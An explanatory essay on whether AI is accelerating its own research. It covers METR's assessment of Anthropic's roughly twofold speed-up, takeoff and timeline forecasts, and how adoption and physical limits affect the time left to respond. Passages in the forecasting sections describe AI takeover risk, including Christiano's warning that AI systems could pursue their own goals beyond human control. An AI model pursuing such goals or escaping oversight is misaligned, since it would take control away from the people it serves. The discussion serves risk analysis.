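One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. The number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but maintaining that rate eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also expects bottlenecks. If AI speeds up most steps in a process, the remaining steps will limit its overall speed, and physical constraints such as heat will make chips harder to improve further. Finally, he questions whether better inputs produce proportionately more intelligence. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear improvement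 in areas such as computer chess.

The chip figures are weaker evidence against the feedback loop than they first seem. From the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than 20 times. Each doubling of researchers therefore went with about five doublings of transistors. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, and twice the transistors had meant twice the research labour, *r* would have been well above 1, and the loop would have continued even though ideas were becoming much harder to find.

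Thorstad's point about intelligence is harder to answer. A million copies of a mediocre researcher might never have the idea that one excellent researcher would have had, and Ord agrees that a model of efficiency does not explain a real intelligence explosion. The bottlenecks are also a serious problem, because AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and software that proposes ten times as many experiments does not supply the chips to run them.

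### Is AI already improving faster?

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, and most of the tasks involve software. At a 50% success rate, the model behind the original ChatGPT had a time horizon of about 30 seconds, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The time horizon was 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

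METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, puts the newer rate at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. But AI doing research need not be the cause of the faster growth. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies use a sizeable fraction of their compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. On that view, the faster growth is a temporary boost from expanding a method for which companies had previously used little compute.

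A long time horizon at a 50% success rate also overstates how much work a company can delegate to a model. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A research manager who needs dependable work would care more about the 80% figure.

METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough, because long tasks are expensive to build and check. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* pointed out that a time horizon of 12 hours was already close to the maximum METR could measure. METR has since put Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, at 16 hours or more, and considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable. So time horizons became uninformative in 2026, just when a further acceleration would have been most interesting.

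The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. The pace has since stayed about the same. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year. So progress in the best public models did accelerate, but mainly in 2024, when AI could do far less research than it can now, and there is little sign of a second acceleration in 2026. People who believe that the loop has begun usually explain this by saying that the most capable models are not public.

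### What AI companies report about themselves

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, its family of AI models, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure also doesn't measure how fast the work goes. If Claude took over a quarter of the projects and worked at the same speed as the staff it replaced, the figure would be 25%, but research would speed up only if those staff found other useful work.

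Employees report much larger effects. In informal Slack polls in October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the answers very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them.

METR (2026) had already criticised a risk report that Anthropic issued in February, which used a staff survey to assess the risk from automated research. METR objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and noted that in its own earlier research it had found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to questions of this type.

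Even an accurate answer of 12 would not mean that the company moved 12 times faster. Suppose AI makes people 12 times as fast at half of their work and no faster at the other half. A job that used to take 24 days now takes 13, one for the first half and 12 for the second, so it goes only about 1.8 times faster. If staff must then wait for a training run to finish, the gain is smaller still.

METR (2026) tried another approach in September, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. METR had ten working days of access and used five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Such tests can show whether a model can do certain pieces of research, but measuring how much faster a whole company is moving generally takes internal data.

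### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR obtained such data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Four METR researchers investigated for 11 weeks. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, records of how much code its staff produced, and figures on its training compute, the efficiency of its algorithms, and its spending on AI agents. The researchers also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

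METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Team members disagreed, and the estimate is the view of most of those who worked on the project.

The main number that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it covers newer models that were still internal, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Including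 unreleased models may partly explain why the public trend looks steadier. The public index also follows the best model from any company, so Anthropic could speed up relative to its own past without raising the pace of the whole field.

METR inferred the cause of the acceleration by elimination, supported by interviews and surveys. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training compute at a faster rate. Because diminishing returns make a sudden acceleration surprising, METR concluded that some other input must have grown a great deal. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty, and thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. No experiment tested how much slower Anthropic would have been without AI.

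METR lists several ways it might be wrong. The index relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving less at vaguer work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to an ordinary pace would look like an acceleration. METR may also be underestimating the acceleration, since some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

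Where the true figure falls in METR's range of 1.3 to 3 could decide whether a response comes in time. In the earlier example, with a ten-year window and a response that takes six years, the response comes too late if technology moves more than about 1.7 times faster. But test scores at one company are only an indirect measure of how fast dangers approach, and the effect also depends on how long the acceleration lasts. A twofold acceleration that lasted one year would shorten a ten-year window by only one year, while one that lasted longer or kept growing would shorten it much more.

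METR therefore also looked for obstacles, and found no evidence of limits on algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This finding also supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, which depends on the same trends continuing, at least for that year. But METR changed its mind about the obstacles several times as it received more detailed information, and says it is not confident in its assessment.

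### Can the public trust the result?

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR admits that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, publishing the full report would have helped outsiders judge the danger but would also have made it arrive sooner.

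Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who thinks the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is far more alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs more concrete evidence. The magazine also describes doubts about METR's independence, since the nonprofit needs the company's cooperation to do its work. One co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR now requires researchers in that position to withdraw. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

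Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than METR's conclusion. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a great deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR was able to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

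In September Anthropic still found no sustained twofold speed-up. The technical report released with Claude Opus 5.5 that month gave an estimate of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) Anthropic and METR may disagree less than they appear to, because a sustained twofold speed-up is a stricter standard than a best estimate of about two, which METR gave in October. METR also had newer models to examine.

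The exact figure matters because companies use such measurements to decide when they need stronger precautions. Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, so if the models had crossed it by mid-July, outsiders lost almost four months in which they could have responded.

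Some well-informed people had expected much less. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Mowshowitz was not surprised. He thinks people should have taken AI companies more seriously, because they had been saying for some time that research was accelerating.

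Evidence from OpenAI later in November pointed the other way. On a measure similar to METR's main one, the company found that its models' rate of improvement had increased only slightly. Mother Jones says that OpenAI published richer data than Anthropic's report did. OpenAI also found AI assistance valuable, and many employees were using AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. So a company can use AI very heavily without its results accelerating much. Anthropic may have found better uses for AI, or the two measures may differ in an important way, but outsiders cannot settle this while Anthropic keeps its most useful data secret.

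### Could the loop run without people?

Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by helping people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish's statement, METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models without human help. Until it can, researchers have to choose the problems and judge the results, which limits how quickly AI can help build better AI.

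Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could do without that help in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. The team repeated one of the studies with an OpenAI model and got a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. But since the agents could do the engineering, they probably lacked something closer to scientific judgement, which tests with checkable answers do not measure well.

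Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback from AI to AI research is not yet self-sustaining, which is compatible with a twofold acceleration at Anthropic. AI can make a research team twice as fast even if progress would slow down once the company stopped adding people and chips. In the equation, this is the case where *r* is below 1. A single year's doubling of the pace is too little evidence to tell whether *r* is above or below 1.

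## What do capability forecasts imply about the time left?

A forecast of when AI will automate AI research, whether in 2027 or 2040, estimates only how long people have to prepare. The time they would then have to react depends on the length of the takeoff, the period from AI that automates AI research to AI far beyond the best human experts. Forecasters who agree on when the takeoff will begin can still disagree by decades about when it will end.

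### Preparing and reacting

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a response takes six years and must be in place before the takeoff ends. The latest year to begin is then the year when AI automates AI research, plus the length of the takeoff in years, minus six. The table shows the latest starting year for some invented dates.

| | One-year takeoff | Thirteen-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **AI research automated in 2028** | 2023 | 2035 |
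| **AI research automated in 2040** | 2035 | 2047 |

An early date with a slow takeoff and a late date with a fast one both give 2035, but they call for different responses. A government that waits for proof could succeed in the early, slow case, because by 2035 it would have watched automated research for seven years. It could write rules for systems it had examined, and correct the rules that failed. The same approach would fail in the late, fast case, because governments would have to start five years before any such system existed, with only forecasts to go on, and their rules would have to work almost at once.

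If automation comes early and the takeoff is fast, it is already too late to begin a six-year response. People could then use only plans made in advance, or measures that take weeks, such as an emergency order.

The table may also overstate the time available. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes several dates that people confuse, including when AI research no longer needs humans, when the point of no return comes, and when an AI takeover becomes visible. The time to respond runs out at the point of no return, which could come well before the takeoff ends.

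### How long would a takeoff last?

The best-known estimate comes from AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo founded this forecasting group. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long humans would need to finish the remaining research without AI tools or extra compute, then divides that time by how much AI would speed up the research.

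The forecast estimates that, at a human pace, it would take 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than any human researcher, and another 95 years to reach superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. But it assumes AI would make research 25 times faster at the start of the first stage and 250 times faster at the start of the second. At 250 times the human pace, 95 years of work would take less than five months. The forecast's central dates are July 2027 for the superhuman researcher and April 2028 for superintelligence, nine months apart.

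These estimates are very uncertain. The 80% interval for the 95-year figure runs from 2.4 years to a million, and the range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Even someone who accepts every step of the method has little reason to plan for nine months in particular.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticises the speed-up factors, which imply that AI would do well over a century of human work in those few months. Amdahl's law is a formal version of Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. For research to go 250 times faster, no more than 0.4% of the original work can stay at its old pace, even if AI does all the rest instantly. Training runs and large experiments could easily exceed that share. AI might avoid some of them by learning more from small experiments, but it would have to avoid nearly all of them to reach that speed.

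*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, explains that a takeoff might still be fast because better software can run on chips that companies already own, so progress would not have to wait for new factories.

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* describes the opposite case, in which AI that builds its own successors might appear between 2028 and 2032 but would learn slowly, because it would have to build a new model each time it learned. The growth of compute would slow after 2032, and only a huge industrial expansion would make this cycle a thousand times faster, by about 2050. This would give people some twenty years to observe self-improving AI before a takeoff. But the essay accepts that somebody could at any time invent a superintelligence that learns efficiently, which would spread quickly across all the chips built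 by then, so people could not count on having the full twenty years.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Several forecasters changed their timelines because METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Five days after that finding, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts for the AI Futures Project in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They define its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

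They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Since they don't expect the superhuman researcher until 2027, they must think it quite possible that the next stage will take less than a year.

The forecasters calculate from METR's figures that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4%. They tried to find out why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

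They then estimated in several ways when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing promising ideas, gave July or September 2027. Extending the trend in how much help staff say they get from AI gave mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched the 1.7 figure, and a later date when the runs also had to match a slower pace in May.

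Several of these methods use the same evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. METR would not have been surprised if the overall acceleration had been only a factor of 1.3, which would move several of the dates later together. Mowshowitz broadly agrees with the shift towards earlier dates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%.

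The most alarming forecast that month came from Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board who formerly led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In the Hinton Lectures, a series on the dangers of advanced AI, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and some risk within six to twelve months. He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that people would be as powerless to stop them as an individual would be to stop the US military. He was not speaking for OpenAI.

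Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real chance is much lower, because he does not expect people to take the fastest route, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He also said he had no quantitative model or comparable past events from which to calculate a probability, so any estimate is a matter of opinion.

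In an interview released on 16 November, a director of the OpenAI Foundation put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if the current pace continued, according to Head Topics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*. His evidence was METR's report and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month. Those results show how suddenly a field can speed up, but AI research may not follow the same course, because checking a proof is easier than finding out whether a new training method works. The forecast is also only about capability, whereas a takeover would require AI systems that seek power and people who fail to stop them.

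Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even the people most worried about AI takeover usually think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

### Do definitions explain the disagreement?

Other groups give much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, and superforecasters with excellent records of predicting world events, when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its demanding definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. But these dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly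 a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by 2050.

In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people predict future events, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The later milestone requires, among other things, a robot that can put together a complicated model car, but an AI system could take over AI research without being able to do that.

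Forecasts of AI capabilities can depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about machines that could take over every occupation, the date was 2116, 69 years later, although the two achievements are nearly the same.

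| Forecast | When made | What has to happen | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company prefers AI researchers alone to the best humans without AI | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | AI passes a set of tests that includes assembling a model car | Median October 2032 |
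| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines could take over every occupation | 50% chance by 2116 |

Definitions explain some of the spread, but they cannot explain the two-decade gap between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and such AI would probably meet the institute's standard. The institute also asked whether most of its panel would agree that AGI existed, which might happen only after AGI arrives, and it held its survey about six months before METR's report. Neither difference seems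 enough to explain the gap, so the two groups must really disagree about how fast AI will improve.

### How good have the forecasters been?

Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post he wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges the post to have been mostly right. Kokotajlo got some dates wrong, such as when AI would first beat people at the board game Diplomacy, and he predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. The Astral Codex Ten assessment is not impartial, because its author helped write AI 2027.

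The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved back and forth since AI 2027, a scenario in which AI passes the human level in mid-2027. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published eight months after the scenario, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian news report from January 2026, quotes Kokotajlo as saying that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. The new forecast for superintelligence was 2034.

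By April the dates were moving earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The change was partly a response to new data, but Kokotajlo had also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete with 80% reliability. After seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do, he lowered this length from three years of a skilled person's work to one. The project's dates hardly changed in August, then jumped in November.

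The group deserves credit for publishing and explaining these changes. But its forecast moved by several years and back again in 19 months, so the difference between 2027 and 2029 isn't reliable.

Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd himself. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks someone who had expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. The Forecasting Research Institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

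This is a good reason to move the institute's 2050 date earlier, but it isn't enough to work out by how much. Eighteen months is a short record, and large amounts of money and compute were going into AI throughout. People who correctly predict that existing methods will keep improving may still be wrong about whether AI can run its own research, which it has never done.

### Why some expect a longer wait

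Sceptics also have arguments that do not depend on the forecasters' poor record. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who dismissed AI 2027 as a work of fiction, has long argued that neural networks cope badly with situations unlike those in their training data. The computer scientist Yann LeCun calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He thinks an intelligent system needs a model of the physical world to predict the effects of its actions, and that learning from text does not provide one.

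If Marcus and LeCun are right, superintelligence will need new ideas. AI with the weaknesses they describe might still automate much of AI research before getting stuck, because the work is mostly digital and developers can train AI on huge numbers of examples of it. Their arguments are therefore stronger reasons to expect a slow takeoff than a late one. But an automated researcher might find the missing ideas sooner than people would.

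Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the forecasts rely on benchmarks, which favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messy. He looked at how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and found that it handled much shorter tasks than the forecasts implied. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend had predicted.

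In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin gives another reason for caution. METR's rule of thumb is that a model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a certain length always completes a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. More attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes. A company would still need its researchers if AI always failed at a third of their tasks.

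Naam's evidence is the best reason to doubt a 2027 date, because it concerns the work that AI would have to take over. But he used little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found a twofold acceleration, so both findings could be correct.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejects the idea that superintelligence will start suddenly. In *AI will not "launch" again (Intelligence Explosion II)*, Bryson (2026) suggests that one could say it has been under way for the 10,000 years since people began to write. She is more worried about current problems, including threats to democracy, extreme inequality and damage to the environment. She thinks people who are counting down to a takeoff are neglecting them.

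### How to act when forecasters disagree

Governments do not have to decide which forecaster is right before they act. Let *p* be the chance that the response window is short, *H* the harm that would follow if nobody had prepared, *f* the fraction of that harm that preparation would prevent, and *C* the cost of preparing. Preparation is worth its cost if

*p* · *f* · *H* > *C*

Suppose the harm is 1,000 units, and a plan that costs 2 units would prevent a tenth of it. The plan is worthwhile if *p* is above 2%. Now suppose an official gives nine-tenths of her weight to a sceptic's estimate of 1% and a tenth to an alarmed forecaster's estimate of 50%. Her own estimate is 5.9%, so she should adopt the plan. She should reject a stricter measure that prevents the same amount of harm but costs 20 units, because it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 20%.

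The numbers are invented, but real forecasts also give some chance of an early date that the median doesn't show. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023, whose median was 2047, gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027.

The same reasoning can be abused. If *H* is large enough, even a tiny *p* seems to justify almost any expense, including on made-up dangers. So however great the danger, spending needs to be backed by real evidence for *p*, such as METR's measurements, and by some reason to think the plan would work.

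Acting too early also has drawbacks. Rules written for today's systems may not fit the ones that turn out to be dangerous, and broad restrictions could delay useful medicines or software. Officials who work on AI have less time for the problems that worry Bryson. False alarms also reduce trust. The title of the Romanian report from January translates as "The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon". By November the same forecasters were warning about 2027 again, and people who remembered the first revision had some reason to dismiss the new warning.

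Waiting can be sensible if better evidence will arrive while there is still time to use it. In the early, slow case, a government could wait several years and write better rules as a result. With a fast takeoff, the evidence might not arrive until it is too late to start.

Mowshowitz says a plan is no good if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it fails when events take longer. Standby measures can avoid both faults. For example, a legislature could agree in advance on emergency powers that take effect only if independent auditors find that AI is speeding up research several-fold. Lawmakers would do the slow work of drafting the law now, and if the auditors never found such a speed-up, the main loss would be the time spent on it.

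## Could slow adoption and physical limits leave more time?

Even if AI becomes far more capable in 2027, the harm could come much later, because somebody has to put the new capability to use first. People and organisations change their habits slowly, and factories take years to build. If most dangers depend on widespread adoption or new factories, humanity may have longer to respond than capability forecasts suggest.

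The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that slow adoption could leave more time in an April 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology". In a guide to the essay that September, they argued that a long chain of causes separates better AI from its effects on society, and that both benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI rather than when companies develop it. In their view, governments therefore have many chances to step in and need to worry less about how fast capabilities grow. They still expect AI to have profound effects, and compare it to electricity.

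They divide the chain into four stages. Researchers find a new method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan gave the example of large language models. Companies turned them into AI code editors, which individuals then used to make simple apps. The last stage is often the slowest because many people have to agree to change. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it.

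A company can complete the second stage for hundreds of millions of people in a day, which makes AI seem to spread faster than it does. Nearly a year after OpenAI first released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

Narayanan and Kapoor think even self-improving AI would not remove these delays, because a better model does not change the law or reorganise a hospital. But they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

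### How quickly are firms adopting AI?

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share saying yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If the share keeps rising by the same number of points each year, half of American firms will be using AI in late 2029.

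Firms have also predicted their own adoption well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms were using AI around the start of the year and that 22% expected to be using it within six months. The actual figure in July was just under 22%. More capable models came out during those months, but they did not cause a sudden rise in adoption.

The survey has changed its wording twice, so comparisons over longer periods can mislead. In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI used in any business function, not just in "producing goods or services", which produced much higher figures. In October 2026 it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The first two surveys with the new wording gave 24.2% and 25.0%.

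The Census figure also gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 41% use AI, by Willison's calculation. Employees may also use AI without their firm reporting it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025, when about 18% of firms had adopted AI.

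But much of this use is shallow. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

The essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but argues that this does not make AI like earlier technologies. Firms have so far had to fit AI into jobs designed for people. If an AI system could learn a whole job as a new employee does, firms might need to reorganise much less, and adoption could speed up suddenly.

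### More code, but not much more software

Software developers have adopted AI eagerly, so their output shows what can happen when reluctance isn't slowing adoption. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched developers who adopted an AI tool with others who had been similarly active a year earlier, then compared the two groups' output. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work on a task alone. The table shows the combined effect of using all of them.

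| What the researchers counted | Output with AI, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. People still had to decide what to build, review the code and prepare it for users. The researchers also found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months.

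They estimate that the "elasticity of substitution" between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. As an illustration, let *X* be the amount of work that reaches a stage of production and *H* the human effort available there. If the two matter equally, the output of the stage is

*Y* = (½ · *X*⁻³ + ½ · *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. When *X* and *H* are both 1, output is 1. If human effort stays the same, doubling *X* raises output by 21%. Raising *X* tenfold raises output by 26%, and further increases in *X* add almost nothing. Only more human effort, or AI that can do the human part, would raise that limit.

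The 30% figure may understate what the newest tools can do. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article about the research, that the team did not calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents because they cannot release software directly. The study also left out software that companies write for their own use, including the code AI companies use to train their models. And it measured the output of people who wanted others to use their product, whereas someone writing a program to break into a hospital's computers needs no customers and can skip the review.

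### Laboratories, factories and power

Physical work can slow a technology down even if nobody hesitates to adopt it. Cells can only grow so fast, and a trial that follows patients for two years cannot finish sooner. New chips need factories that take years to build, and a new data centre may need new power stations and cables to supply its electricity.

Suppose a dangerous technology is ten years away, with four years of thinking and six years of experiments and construction still to do. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster and changes nothing else, the technology arrives in just over six years, and a government that needs six years to respond is just in time. But AI might also halve the physical work by choosing better experiments. The technology would then arrive in about three years, three years before the government was ready. So a very large speedup in thinking can still leave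 enough time to respond if the physical work takes long enough, but even a modest reduction in the physical work can then make the response too late.

Physical limits also slow the response, because vaccines, masks and replacement equipment have to be manufactured. These limits delay only harms that require building something new, so they offer little protection against an attack that uses existing computers, laboratories or weapons.

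Limits on chips and power restrain frontier AI more than they restrain copies of older systems. They cap the size of the largest training runs and the number of AI workers a company can run at once. But as software improves, people can get the same capability from fewer chips, so a dangerous capability can keep spreading even if no new chip factories open.

### Which dangers have to wait?

Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that slow adoption protects people from every danger. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can prepare.

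Slow adoption and physical limits may delay **cyberattacks** least, because an attack needs only a capable system and someone willing to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly hopeful about defence in the long run. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have been better than people at finding some kinds of software flaw. Defenders gained from these tools because they had better access to their own systems. But the early internet also had a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time.

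Slow adoption could make this danger worse. Kent Applied reports that in early October, 63% of American health care and social assistance businesses told the Census Bureau they had not used AI. These businesses can still benefit when a supplier uses AI to find a flaw and automatically sends out a fix, but not if the supplier no longer updates their equipment.

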